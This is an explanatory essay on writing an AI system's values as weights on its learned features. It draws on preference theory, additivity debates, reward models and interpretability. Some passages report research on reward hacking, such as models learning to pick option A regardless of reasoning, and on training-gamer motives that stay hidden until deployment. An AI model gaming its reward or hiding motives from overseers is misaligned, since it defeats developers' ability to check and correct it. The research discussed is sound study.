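# Writing an AI system's values as weights on its own concepts

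## What it means to write values as weights on features

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people want them to pursue, but much of it uses the word "values" loosely. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a proxy for them. One way to be explicit is to write a system's values as a list of properties, each with a number for how much it counts. This weighted-feature format takes the properties from concepts that the system itself has learned.

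In symbols, the value of a situation or a text x is

V(x) = w1·φ1(x) + w2·φ2(x) + ... + wn·φn(x)

Each φ (the Greek letter phi) is a feature, a number for how fully x has some property. Each w is a weight, the amount that one unit of the feature adds to the total, or subtracts if the weight is negative. Suppose a question-answering assistant has a weight of 3 on correctness, −2 on flattery and 1 on brevity, and each feature is 1 when an answer has the property and 0 when it doesn't. A correct, flattering and brief answer scores 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. A correct answer that is neither flattering nor brief scores 3, so the assistant favours it. If flattery comes in degrees, a mildly flattering answer with φ = 0.5 loses one point instead of two.

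A weight has meaning only together with the scale of its feature. A weight of −2 on flattery measured from 0 to 1 expresses the same values as a weight of −0.02 on flattery measured from 0 to 100. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change any ranking, so what matters is how the features trade off against each other. Here, a full unit of flattery cancels two thirds of what correctness adds. The format also keeps that tradeoff constant, so a full unit of flattery subtracts two points whether the answer is correct or wrong.

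Assuming that values are a weighted sum of features is less restrictive than it looks, and it is standard in theoretical work on learning from human preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that the sum is linear in the chosen features, which need not be the raw attributes of an outcome. For example, someone who minds flattery mainly when it covers for an error can add a feature for "flattering and wrong" and give it its own weight. But a reader learns less from the list as it needs more of these combinations, and a list with a separate feature for every possible answer would fit any values.

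The idea is older than AI, and decision analysts know it as multi-attribute utility theory. It is motivated by the fact that people usually have reasons for their preferences. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz gives the example of someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because they like the taste or crave the caffeine. Schwarz also separates the properties a person cares about from facts that merely bear on them. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but the walker cares about staying dry, so only dryness belongs on the list of weighted features. Similarly, a textbook reference in the assistant's answer may be a sign that the answer is correct without adding any value of its own.

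### Describing, specifying and rewarding

People use sums of this kind for different purposes, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

When a researcher uses weights to describe what a system already favours, the weights are a hypothesis that the system's choices can refute. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), researchers offered two language models pairs of tasks, let them choose which one to do, and fitted a score to each task that best accounted for the choices. They then looked for that score in the models' internal states. The weighted-feature format would go further and break each task's single score into the properties that produce it.

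People can also specify a system's values by writing down the weights it ought to have. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), community members answered questions about how to allocate donor hearts. Their average weights, scaled to add up to 1, were highest for life years gained per donor (0.37), followed by one-year survival on the waiting list. Efficient transport and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients got 0.1 or less. The simple weighted sum predicted people's answers as well as methods built on language models did, although those methods had access to the participants' own explanations.

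A specification of an AI system's values doesn't need numbers. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, is written in prose. In it, Anthropic generally favors good judgment over strict rules, while acknowledging that relying on judgment makes behavior less predictable and transparent. A list of weights is closer to strict rules because it settles in advance how each conflict is resolved. Either kind of specification is a statement of intent. When Anthropic published the constitution, it warned that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

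The third use is in training. In reinforcement learning a system produces outputs, gets a number for each, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that outputs with high numbers become more likely. For language models the number often comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from people's comparisons to score answers. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe the usual recipe. The network sees two answers to the same question, one of which a person preferred, and training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other. The rule behind this, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

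P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

With the scores of 3 and 2 in the example above, a person would prefer the plainly correct answer about 73% of the time. An ordinary reward model outputs only the total score. Zhang and colleagues built one that computes this total as an explicit weighted sum of features from inside the network.

### Why a reward need not become a value

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded act, so rewarding an assistant by the formula 3, −2, 1 need not produce an assistant with those weights. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. At that moment the robot's network is mostly processing trash and cans, so the press reinforces routines for recognising and moving trash. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the robot will learn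 a routine about the button. Turner limits the argument to model-free policy gradient algorithms and leaves open how it changes when training begins from a language model, whose training text already contains the idea of reward.

Turner also makes a point that matters more for the weights, which is that training for reward equally trains for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a training environment is the only red object, an agent that seeks the goal and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward.

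Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, set up this situation on purpose. They turned school math problems into four-option questions, always put the right answer at option A, and rewarded language models for choosing it. Every reward was accurate, but because the right answer was always A, a weight of 3 on correctness and 0 on "is option A" earned the same reward as the reverse. On a test with shuffled options, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.31, where guessing gives 0.25, and it chose A 94% of the time. Some larger models kept solving the problems. Others reached the right number in their written reasoning but picked A anyway. One small model, asked a single moral question fifty times, chose the harmful option in 84% of its answers when that option was at A and never when it was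 at B. Anyone who had seen only the first arrangement would have mistaken a habit of picking A for a bad value.

Simulated mazes show the same gap with something closer to goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of one colour and one shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on a second object. Afterwards they placed each agent in mazes with two objects, most of them new to it, and recorded which it reached first. The choices were fairly orderly, since one score per object predicted the favoured object in about 90% of held-out pairs. Averaging the scores over all objects that share a colour or a shape gives something much like weights on features. The reward depended on the combination of colour and shape and didn't specify how much each should count, yet the agents tended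 to value shape more than colour. Agents trained in two stages also kept valuing what they had learned to value in the first, even features that the second object lacked. So the weights depended on the network and the order of training as well as on the reward.

More capable systems could have a wider range of motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes several that could all earn the highest reward. A system might seek reward itself, seek some long-term end and do well in training as a means to it, or have a patchwork of smaller motives that, in the right proportions, add up to the rewarded behaviour. The patchwork most resembles the weighted-feature format, but its proportions may differ from those the developers wrote. The differences may stay hidden until late, because nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes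 once the system is in use, as the follow-up essay *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses.

### Why the features should be the system's own

A system that plans has some model of the world, and it can favour one outcome over another only if that model tells them apart. The set of things and properties in terms of which an agent models the world is its ontology. If the assistant's ontology contains no distinction between flattery and ordinary politeness, a weight on flattery has nothing to attach to, whatever its designers intended. (The diamond maximizer, an imagined machine that is supposed to value diamonds and nothing else, is the standard illustration.)

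There is some direct evidence that language models use internal concepts to plan. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and switched on one for "green", the likely last word changed. The intervention worked only at the line break, where the planning seemed to happen. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. *What's the Plan?* uses simpler techniques to show that steering can change an upcoming rhyme in many language models. Ending a line on "rabbit" is a modest aim, but it has the right structure,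 because a concept in the network guides what the network does next.

People can instead define a feature by hand, for example by measuring brevity as a word count. Anyone can check the count without looking inside the system. But a word count gives full marks to a short answer written in impenetrable jargon, and a system can learn to satisfy it without representing what people mean by brevity. Developers often use richer definitions called rubrics, which list criteria in ordinary language. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) also write the resulting reward as a weighted sum, in which a judge, often another language model, scores each criterion. They note that the wording and layout of a criterion can change its score. The meaning of "flattering" in such a sum depends on how the judge interprets it, and the system being trained may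 have a different concept of flattery.

The system's own concepts take part in its computation, but someone has to find them and work out what they cover, and they may not match any human category. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a reusable unit of information recognisable across contexts. They add that it need not have a natural description in human language.

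The search starts with activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes a text. A single activation often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers usually look for a direction, a fixed combination of many activations that grows stronger when a particular concept is present. They call this internal pattern a feature too. According to Barez and colleagues, a feature's strength should predict the presence of the concept, and changing that strength should change the model's behaviour to match. If a pattern passes both tests, its strength in a text x can serve as the number φ(x).

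A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect one concept from a model's activations. To build one for flattery, a researcher collects flattering and unflattering answers, records the activations each produces, and fits a formula that separates the two groups. A probe can detect only concepts that someone has labeled. Even when it succeeds, it shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it.

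A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites an activation as a few active entries from a large learned list of features. It is trained to reconstruct the original numbers closely while keeping most entries at zero. Zhang and colleagues used a list sixteen times as long as the activation. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the list has 65,536 entries, and their settings let 192 be active at once. A person or another language model then names each entry by reading the texts that activate it and guessing what they have in common.

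Whether this format can work for real systems depends on three questions. The first is whether a list of reasonable length can capture the values worth writing down, since they may depend on too many combinations of properties. The second is whether anyone can learn the weights from choices and comparisons, given that different weights can fit the same record equally well. The third is whether researchers can find the features inside a trained network and keep identifying them correctly, so that the entry labelled "flattery" still tracks flattery after further training has changed the network.

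## When preferences can be reduced to weights on properties

An agent's preferences can depend on the properties of things even if the same property counts in favor of one thing and against another. Even when each property always counts in the same direction, there may be no weights that reproduce the agent's ranking. Dietrich and List proved two theorems that help distinguish these cases in *Where do preferences come from?* (2012).

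### Ranking combinations of properties

Dietrich and List's model starts from a set of alternatives, such as the cakes in a shop, and a set of properties that each alternative either has or lacks. In a given context, only some of these properties affect the agent's preferences. These are called salient, and M is the set of them. For example, someone who has had gallstones may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich. The model doesn't explain why a property becomes salient, which they regard as a question for psychology.

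While M varies, the agent keeps one underlying ranking of combinations of properties, called the weighing relation. To work out a preference between two cakes, cross out every property that isn't in M and look up the two remaining combinations in the ranking. If ≥ means "ranks at least as high as", then

x is at least as good as y, given M, if and only if {x's properties in M} ≥ {y's properties in M}

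Preferences that work in this way are property-based. In Dietrich and List's example there are four cakes, one for each way of being sweet or not and healthy or not, and the weighing relation is

{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > {}

where {} is the combination with neither property. When both properties are salient, the agent ranks the four cakes in this order. When only sweetness is salient, the two sweet cakes tie and both beat the other two. When nothing is salient, all four cakes tie. One ranking of combinations produces a different order of the cakes for each M.

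Theorem 1 gives the conditions under which an agent's preferences across contexts are property-based, meaning that they come from a single weighing relation. The agent must be indifferent between alternatives that have the same salient properties (Axiom 1). Making a further property salient must not change the agent's preference between two alternatives that both lack it (Axiom 2). If the intersection of any two possible sets of salient properties is also a possible set, then preferences are property-based exactly when they satisfy both axioms.

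The theorem needs the intersections to rule out preferences that reverse between contexts. Suppose the only possible sets of salient properties are {sweet, cheap} and {sweet, healthy}, and consider a sweet cake and a plain one that are both expensive and unhealthy. The agent could prefer the sweet cake under the first set and the plain one under the second, because neither set contains the other and so Axiom 2 doesn't apply. But if sweetness can also be salient by itself, Axiom 2 forces the preference under {sweet} to match the preference under each of the larger sets, so those two must match each other. The proof of the theorem uses the same step to show that the ranking of two combinations doesn't depend on which context is used to determine it.

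Theorem 2 replaces Axiom 2 with a stronger condition, Axiom 3. A newly salient property must leave a preference unchanged whenever it fails to discriminate between the two alternatives, which includes the case where both of them have it. If every subset of a possible M is also possible, preferences satisfy Axioms 1 and 3 exactly when they come from a weighing relation that is separable. This means that for any combinations S1 and S2, and any further properties T that are in neither of them and can occur with both,

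S1 ≥ S2 if and only if S1 ∪ T ≥ S2 ∪ T

Separability means that if one combination of properties is better than another, it stays better when the same extra properties are added to both. The cake ranking above is separable because sweetness improves both healthy and unhealthy cakes. Dietrich and List don't think rational preferences have to be separable. In general, they defend only the weaker Axiom 2, because they don't want to rule out in advance that properties interact.

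### From a ranking to numbers

Weights reproduce the original cake ranking easily. With 1 for sweetness and 2 for health, the four combinations score 3, 2, 1 and 0. Now suppose that the agent likes sweetness in a healthy cake but finds it sickly in an unhealthy one:

{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {} > {sweet}

These preferences are still property-based, but no pair of weights fits them. Write s for the weight on sweetness and h for the weight on health. The agent prefers the sweet and healthy cake to the merely healthy one, so s + h > h, which makes s positive. But it also prefers the cake with neither property to the merely sweet one, so 0 > s, which makes s negative. The ranking also violates Axiom 3. When only sweetness is salient, the agent prefers the plain healthy cake to the sweet healthy one. Making health salient too reverses that preference, even though health doesn't distinguish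 the two cakes.

Adding a third feature, which is 1 when a cake is both sweet and healthy and 0 otherwise, allows the weights to produce the right order. With weights of −1 for sweetness, 2 for health and 2 for the third feature, a sweet and healthy cake scores 3, one that is only healthy scores 2, one that is neither scores 0, and one that is only sweet scores −1.

Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* describes a more extreme failure. A bomb goes off if a switch in London and a switch in Chicago are in opposite positions. Both are now up, and a villain in each city plans to flip the switch there. There is reason to panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards, but not if both do or neither does. The four possibilities can be plotted as the corners of a square. The two that call for panic are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two. A weighted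 sum with a threshold can only separate cases with a straight line, so no weights on "the London villain gets through" and "the Chicago villain gets through" give the right verdict in all four cases. Keeling notes that the same limit is well known in machine learning, where it restricts what the simplest neural networks can compute.

Both examples violate separability, which any ranking that comes from weights must satisfy. It would be convenient if the converse also held, so that checking separability were enough. The statistician Bruno de Finetti asked essentially this question about probability: if someone can say which of any two events is more likely, and the answers satisfy a condition of the same form as separability, do probabilities always exist that match? In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that they don't. Conder and Slinko (2003), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture*,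 restate their example, which needs five elements. Call them a, b, c, d and e and read them as five desirable properties. The ranking of all 32 combinations is separable and includes these four comparisons:

- {a, c} > {b, d, e}
- {b, d} > {a, e}
- {b, e} > {c, d}
- {d, e} > {b}

If such weights existed, the four left-hand sides would add up to more than the four right-hand sides. But the left-hand sides together contain a once, b twice, c once, d twice and e twice, and so do the right-hand sides. The totals are therefore equal, so no such weights exist.

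With fewer than five elements, a separable ranking without ties always has weights. With five or more, it has weights only if it also satisfies what measurement theorists call cancellation conditions, which forbid any set of comparisons that adds up to a contradiction like the one above. There is no single such condition to check. Conder and Slinko show that a ranking with seven elements can pass the tests for contradictions among four, five and six comparisons and still have no weights.

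The gap may matter less in practice than the theorem suggests. If the five properties have weights of 12, 11, 10, 6 and 5, each of the four comparisons is an exact tie (22 to 22, 17 to 17, 16 to 16 and 11 to 11). Breaking these ties in the directions listed, using a construction that Conder and Slinko describe, gives a separable ranking that no weights reproduce exactly. Of the 496 pairs of combinations, these weights put 487 in the right order and leave nine tied. Someone using them to predict this agent's preferences would never predict a wrong one, but would miss a few slight ones. Not every separable ranking comes this close to having weights, but the example shows that a list of weights can describe preferences very well without representing them exactly.

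The gap also closes when features come in degrees, as conjoint measurement shows. This theory, which Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set out in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), derives numbers from comparisons between things that vary in several respects by measuring one feature against another. Suppose an assistant prefers short answers and dislikes flattery. A certain amount of flattery exactly cancels the benefit of cutting an answer from 300 words to 200. Starting from that amount, a further increase in flattery cancels the benefit of the same cut again. The two steps of flattery carry equal weight because each cancels the same cut, and counting such steps gives a scale for flattery without asking the assistant for a number.

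The procedure needs an exact match to exist at each step, an assumption called restricted solvability. It also needs the Archimedean condition, that enough small steps add up to any large one. Given these assumptions and at least three features that matter, separability is enough for an additive representation. With only two features, a further cancellation condition is necessary. The resulting numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, whereas for the four cakes, weights of 1 and 2 fit the preferences as well as weights of 1 and 10. Narens (1974) shows in *Minimal conditions for additive conjoint measurement and qualitative probability* that the representation comes closer to being unique as a finite structure gains elements.

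### Properties as the agent perceives them

If salience shifts, a fixed list of weights doesn't determine what an agent will do. One also has to know which entries are switched on. When the weighing relation is additive, the format becomes

V(x, given M) = the sum of wi·φi(x) over the features i in M

A game in Dietrich and List's 2012 paper shows that changing which properties are salient can change a player's choice even when the weights stay the same. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Every unit of salient payoff has the same weight. A player for whom only their own payoff is salient does better by defecting, whatever the other does (3 against 2, or 1 against 0). A player for whom both payoffs are salient does better by cooperating (4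 against 3, or 3 against 2). Someone who had watched a player only in contexts where the player's own payoff was salient might conclude that the player puts no weight on other people, and would then wrongly predict defection in a context where both payoffs are salient.

Dietrich and List also describe this using what they call a double ontology. The modeller has one description of the alternatives, and the agent has another that depends on context. A perception function maps each alternative as the modeller describes it to the alternative as the agent perceives it, which here is the combination of its salient properties. The agent's preferences over perceived alternatives never change, but its preferences over the modeller's alternatives change with its perception. For example, someone who perceives a café latte and an Australian flat white as the same drink is indifferent between them. After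 learning to tell them apart, they may prefer one, even though what they fundamentally like hasn't changed.

Dietrich and List doubt that new information can explain every such change, as a more traditional account would claim. A person fighting alcohol addiction may refuse to enter a bar because they expect the tempting properties of wine to become salient inside and reverse their preference, even though they don't expect to learn anything about wine. Learning also tends to be permanent, since it rules possibilities out, while people can switch back and forth between preferences as the context changes.

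The two readings give the same predictions, and Dietrich and List leave the choice between them to psychology. But the double ontology suits the weighted-feature format, because it attaches the stable values to the alternatives as the system represents them. Researchers may describe two answers as differing in flattery, but the assistant may not perceive that difference in every context. Whether salience shifts with context in language models is an empirical question.

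Some apparent shifts in preference can be explained without changing M. A dinner guest who always politely takes the second-largest slice of cake has no consistent preference over the slices themselves. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, explain the guest's choices with a relational property, one that an option has only in relation to its context, such as being the largest slice on the plate. The weight on taking the largest slice can stay constant while the slice that has this property changes. They also point out that such explanations can predict choices among options the agent has never met, because new options recombine old properties. This is much of the appeal of a list of weights, since a ranking of past options doesn't cover new ones.

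Schwarz finds a weakness in the notion of salience. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea, and the café serves coffee in red cups and tea in blue ones. A model that treats cup colour as the only salient property predicts the right choice, although colour isn't the person's reason. Dietrich and List don't define salience in a way that rules this out. Schwarz suggests that they could define salient properties as the agent's reasons for the preference, but then the model presupposes the notion of a reason and can't explain it. An AI system's internal computation may offer evidence about its reasons that its choices alone don't.

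### Whether the right list makes value additive

Adding a feature for a combination repaired the cake example. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends a general version of this move. He treats each thing that ultimately matters to an agent, such as how much pain it is in or how much money it has, as a way of dividing all possible situations into groups. Overlaying these divisions gives a finer grid, and each cell settles everything the agent cares about. Schwarz hypothesizes that a cell's value is always the sum of the values of its components, such as "no pain" and "owns £10".

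The obvious counterexamples involve things that are good separately and bad together. Schwarz likes riding his bike and likes listening to music but doesn't like doing both at once. He explains that he also cares about being able to focus on what he is doing, and the combination interferes with that. Kant is supposed to have held that happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. Schwarz replies that another value is involved, namely that people get what they deserve. In both cases, adding up the weights works again once the missing value is included.

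The view also doesn't require that twice as much of a good thing be twice as good. When a commenter objected that people get less from each additional unit of most goods, Schwarz answered that the value of a component could be, for example, the logarithm of the quantity. In the weighted-feature format, φ can be the logarithm of wealth, and the total value is still a weighted sum.

Schwarz sees separability as the real constraint and addition as a convenient way to express it. If swapping one component for another sometimes improves things and sometimes makes them worse, that is a sign the list of components is incomplete. So he treats additivity more as a rule for thinking systematically about value than as a discovery about it. The step from separability to addition depends on the background assumptions of conjoint measurement, which he acknowledges may easily fail.

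A commenter named Robbie uses Schwarz's treatment of Kant to explain how restricted solvability could fail. Once desert is on the list, one component describes both how happy a person is and whether they deserve it. If the happiness of deserving people always matters more than that of undeserving people, the possible values of this component might fall into two separate ranges, say from 0 to 1 for the undeserving and from 10 to 11 for the deserving. No adjustment of happiness and desert would then exactly match a change elsewhere that is worth 5. Robbie wonders whether one could embed the situation in a larger, imaginary one that fills the gap, derive the numbers there, and then restrict them to the original. Schwarz agrees that the assumption looks like a typical demand for richness and thinks it may not be a serious constraint, though it deserves more thought.

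The five-property ranking of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg shows that embedding can't always succeed. If the ranking had an extension with additive values, those values would also give weights for the original five properties, but no such weights exist. The problem seems unlikely to matter for most realistic lists, which have several graded features that trade off smoothly. It is more serious for an agent with a few all-or-nothing concerns.

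Philosophers have raised a different objection for over a century. G. E. Moore held that some wholes are organic unities, whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives everyday examples: a team of mediocre players who coordinate well can beat a team of brilliant loners, and tasty ingredients can combine into a disgusting dish. Brown thinks such cases count against adding up the values of parts only when the parts can exist separately. Half of a painting can hang on a wall by itself, and if the painting is good because its two halves contrast, neither half contains that contrast. A property such as redness can't exist separately in this way, because anything red must be a particular shade of red.

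The features of an answer are more like redness than like half a painting, because they can't exist on their own. Every correct answer also has some length and tone, so a weight on correctness is what correctness adds to an answer's total value, rather than the value of any answer. Moore's examples therefore count against adding up the values of a team's players or a dish's ingredients, but not against a list that includes features of the whole, such as the team's coordination or the dish's flavour.

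A common way to find a property's weight is to compare two cases that differ only in that property. The philosopher James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One does so, and the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. The two seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight in euthanasia either. According to Brown, Kagan (1988) objects in *The additive fallacy* that arguments of this kind covertly assume additivity. A factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a large difference in another. A researcher makes the same inference by changing one detail of a prompt, recording how a language model's choice changes, and treating the result as the weight of that detail everywhere.

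Jonathan Dancy is known for a more radical position, holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of something in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, he discusses a puzzle of this type from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Inequality is ordinarily a bad feature of an outcome. But suppose it arises only because additional people come to exist whose lives are worth living but worse than everyone else's, and nobody is harmed. Parfit says that the inequality doesn't make this outcome worse, but he still calls it a bad feature.

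Schwarz's method would be to look for a narrower property with a constant weight, perhaps inequality that leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. A holist can reply that the narrower property will have its own exceptions, and that the search may never end. Examples alone can't settle this, since each new exception can prompt a new refinement. For the weighted-feature format, it is enough to ask how many refinements a particular system's values need, which could be few for one system and too many to manage for another.

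Keeling thinks that additive weighing has trouble even with ordinary cases. In his model, each factor contributes its weight if it is present and the opposite if it is absent, and one should act when the total is above zero. In some cases either of two factors is enough to justify acting, and in others it takes both. Keeling proves that the threshold can be set to allow one kind of case or the other, but never both, and argues that no plausible change to the model avoids this. The difficulty is smaller for weights on outcomes, because acting usually has a downside, which is another feature to weigh. If two benefits each have a weight of 2, either one outweighs a downside of 1, but it takes both to outweigh a downside of 3.

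### Values without a common scale

A weighted sum gives every alternative a number, so for any two alternatives, either one is better or they are equally good. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that human values don't always allow such a comparison. They imagine someone choosing between a democratic country with a risk of severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. It may make no sense to say that either choice is better.

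If the two countries were exactly equal in value, a slightly higher wage in one would settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes such options as "on a par", which means they can be compared, but neither is better and they aren't equal. No single set of weights can express this, because if neither option has a higher sum, the sums are equal, and any improvement that counts at all would make one higher.

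Preferences can depend on properties without each property having a single precise weight. Suppose political freedom has a weight anywhere from 2 to 4, security has a weight of 3, and the agent prefers one option only if it scores higher under every weight in the range. The free country scores between 2 and 4 and the secure one scores 3, so the agent has no preference. A wage rise worth 0.1 moves the free country to between 2.1 and 4.1, and the agent still has no preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention utilities that are intervals or vectors as ways to represent such gaps. Dietrich and List's weighing relation can also have gaps, because their approach does not exclude incomplete rankings. Parity is therefore much more of a problem for precise weights than for the idea that preferences depend on properties.

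Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider treating evaluative concepts such as helpfulness as features of a utility function. They see much in favour of this but think it oversimplifies the concepts. Judging whether an action was helpful requires estimating what the other person was trying to do and then deciding whether the action contributed to it. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with a whole field. This is a good objection to features that a programmer defines by observable signs. It is weaker when the feature is a concept that the system has learned, because φ can then be the result of a long computation. As they point out, though, the weighted sum still doesn't record why the agent makes one tradeoff and not another.

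Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' alternative divides a decision into three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. The agent first assesses the options by each value, using a separate procedure for each. It then combines the assessments into a ranking suited to the context, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, it acts on that ranking. One way to combine the assessments is to apply the same fixed weights in every context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention rules that keep a value within set limits, and lexical rules, which give one value absolute priority over another.

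A lexical rule is separable, but weights can't always reproduce it. Suppose an assistant always prefers the more honest of two answers and considers brevity only to break ties. If honesty is all or nothing and brevity ranges from 0 to 1, a weight of 100 on honesty and 1 on brevity reproduces the rule. If honesty comes in continuous degrees, the rule violates the Archimedean condition and no finite weight works, because for any weight there is a difference in honesty so small that brevity outweighs it. Developers therefore can't make a value inviolable just by giving it a large weight, unless the feature measuring it changes in steps of some minimum size.

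### When any values would fit

Adding features saves additivity from many counterexamples, but the freedom to add them could make the format empty. Schwarz accepts that his hypothesis is compatible with any assignment of values. As a last resort, one can treat the complete grid as the only thing that ultimately matters, so that each cell has its own value and there is nothing to add. He replies that most systems of value aren't like this, since things are usually good because of some of their features.

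Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the same point in a mathematical model of inferring a person's values from their feedback. Their model represents value as a weighted sum of features, and they observe that a trivial version always fits. It has one feature, "goodness", with a weight of 1, and the feature's strength in each case is the value of that case. The formula is correct, but to measure goodness in a case, one must already know the case's value, which the formula was supposed to provide.

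Brown proves that even a list with several entries can be empty in this way. For example, suppose three possible outcomes are worth 5, 3 and 0, and the features are "not the first outcome", "not the second" and "not the third". Weights of −1, 1 and 4 on these features reproduce the values exactly. The first outcome has the second and third features, so it gets 1 + 4 = 5, while the second gets −1 + 4 = 3 and the third gets −1 + 1 = 0. But these features don't explain why the first outcome is best. The same method works for any values and any number of outcomes above one.

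The repaired cake list has the same defect. With one weight for sweetness, one for health and one for the combination, it can fit any ranking of the four cakes. The original list, with only two weights, excluded some rankings. In general, n yes-or-no properties have 2^n combinations, so ten have 1,024. Those ten need ten weights if they never interact, 55 if they interact only in pairs, and 1,023 if every combination has its own weight. A list of 1,023 weights can fit any ranking, but a list of 55 still strongly restricts how the 1,024 combinations can be ranked.

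Lang and Forré propose two conditions for a model to be nontrivial. First, knowing the features and how they apply must be easier than knowing the values directly. Second, it must be easy to work out the values from that knowledge and the person's feedback. "Goodness" clearly fails, as do Brown's features. "Correct" and "flattering" plausibly pass, since people can often recognise flattery without having decided how bad it is.

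Variable salience makes it still easier to fit any pattern of preferences, and Dietrich and List address the worry that their model can't be refuted. They show that even a modest restriction has testable consequences. If no more than three properties are ever salient at once, the agent can distinguish at most eight grades of alternative in any context, because three yes-or-no properties have only eight combinations. If the weighing relation is separable and salience is stable, adding the same properties to two alternatives must never reverse the preference between them. A single reversal refutes the combined hypothesis, but doesn't show which part is wrong.

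For an AI system, the features must also be concepts that the system already has, a restriction that the philosophical debate lacks. Suppose the formula fits the system's choices only if we add a feature such as "sweet and healthy". If researchers find an internal concept that tracks this combination and influences choices, the added feature describes something real in the system. If they find no such concept, the analyst has probably added the feature just to make the formula fit.

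### Reasons that carry no weight

Schwarz uses his example of the walker with an umbrella to distinguish two roles that reasons can play. Dryness ultimately matters to the walker, so it is a reason to prefer some situations to others. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella only because it indicates that doing so will help keep the walker dry.

A formula due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey keeps these roles apart. The desirability of an act is the average value of the ways things might turn out if one performs it, with each counted according to its probability. Let staying dry be worth 10 to the walker and having both hands free be worth 2. It is raining, and the chance of staying dry is 0.9 with the umbrella and 0.3 without it. Then

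with the umbrella: 0.9 × 10 + 0 = 9

without the umbrella: 0.3 × 10 + 2 = 5

So the walker takes the umbrella. On a clear day the walker stays dry either way, so the totals are 10 with the umbrella and 12 without it, and the walker leaves it at home. Rain has no weight of its own and reverses the choice only by changing the probabilities.

An observer who put rain on the list of values would be misled. Carrying the umbrella would appear to be worth −2 on clear days and +4 on rainy ones, so no constant weight would fit. The observer would need an additional feature for "umbrella and rain", with a weight of 6, just as the cake example needed a feature for "sweet and healthy". But the walker's values don't interact, since weights of 10 and 2 account for every choice. Additivity can therefore appear to fail because the observer hasn't separated what an agent values from what it believes. Keeling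 describes the same reply to his bomb example, that the villains' progress past the guards matters only because of what it implies about the explosion.

Decisions like the walker's also require more information than the theorems' weights provide, because Dietrich and List set uncertainty aside. Weights of 1 on sweetness and 2 on health rank the four cakes in the same order as weights of 1 and 10. But the two pairs lead to different choices between a cake that is certain to be sweet but unhealthy and a gamble with a 40% chance of a cake that is healthy but not sweet and a 60% chance of one that is neither. The certain cake is worth 1 under both pairs, while the gamble's expected value is 0.8 under the first and 4 under the second. Predicting choices under uncertainty requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking of certain outcomes doesn't always determine.

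To tell whether an agent values a property or only uses it to predict an outcome, one can often hold the outcome fixed and see whether the property still affects the agent's choice. If the walker's whole route is under cover, rain should stop affecting the choice, unless the walker cares about rain itself. If a textbook citation matters to an assistant only as a sign of correctness, it should not affect the assistant's choice among answers it already knows to be correct.

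## Theory of learning the weights, and what a missing feature does

Even if a system's values are weights on known features, someone still has to find the weights, and asking people for them directly often fails. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list what a driver trades off on a highway, such as a safe following distance, a reasonable speed and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Both could drive competently, but they didn't believe they could write down the weights. Showing someone how to drive is easier, so they asked what a machine can learn from watching a driver.

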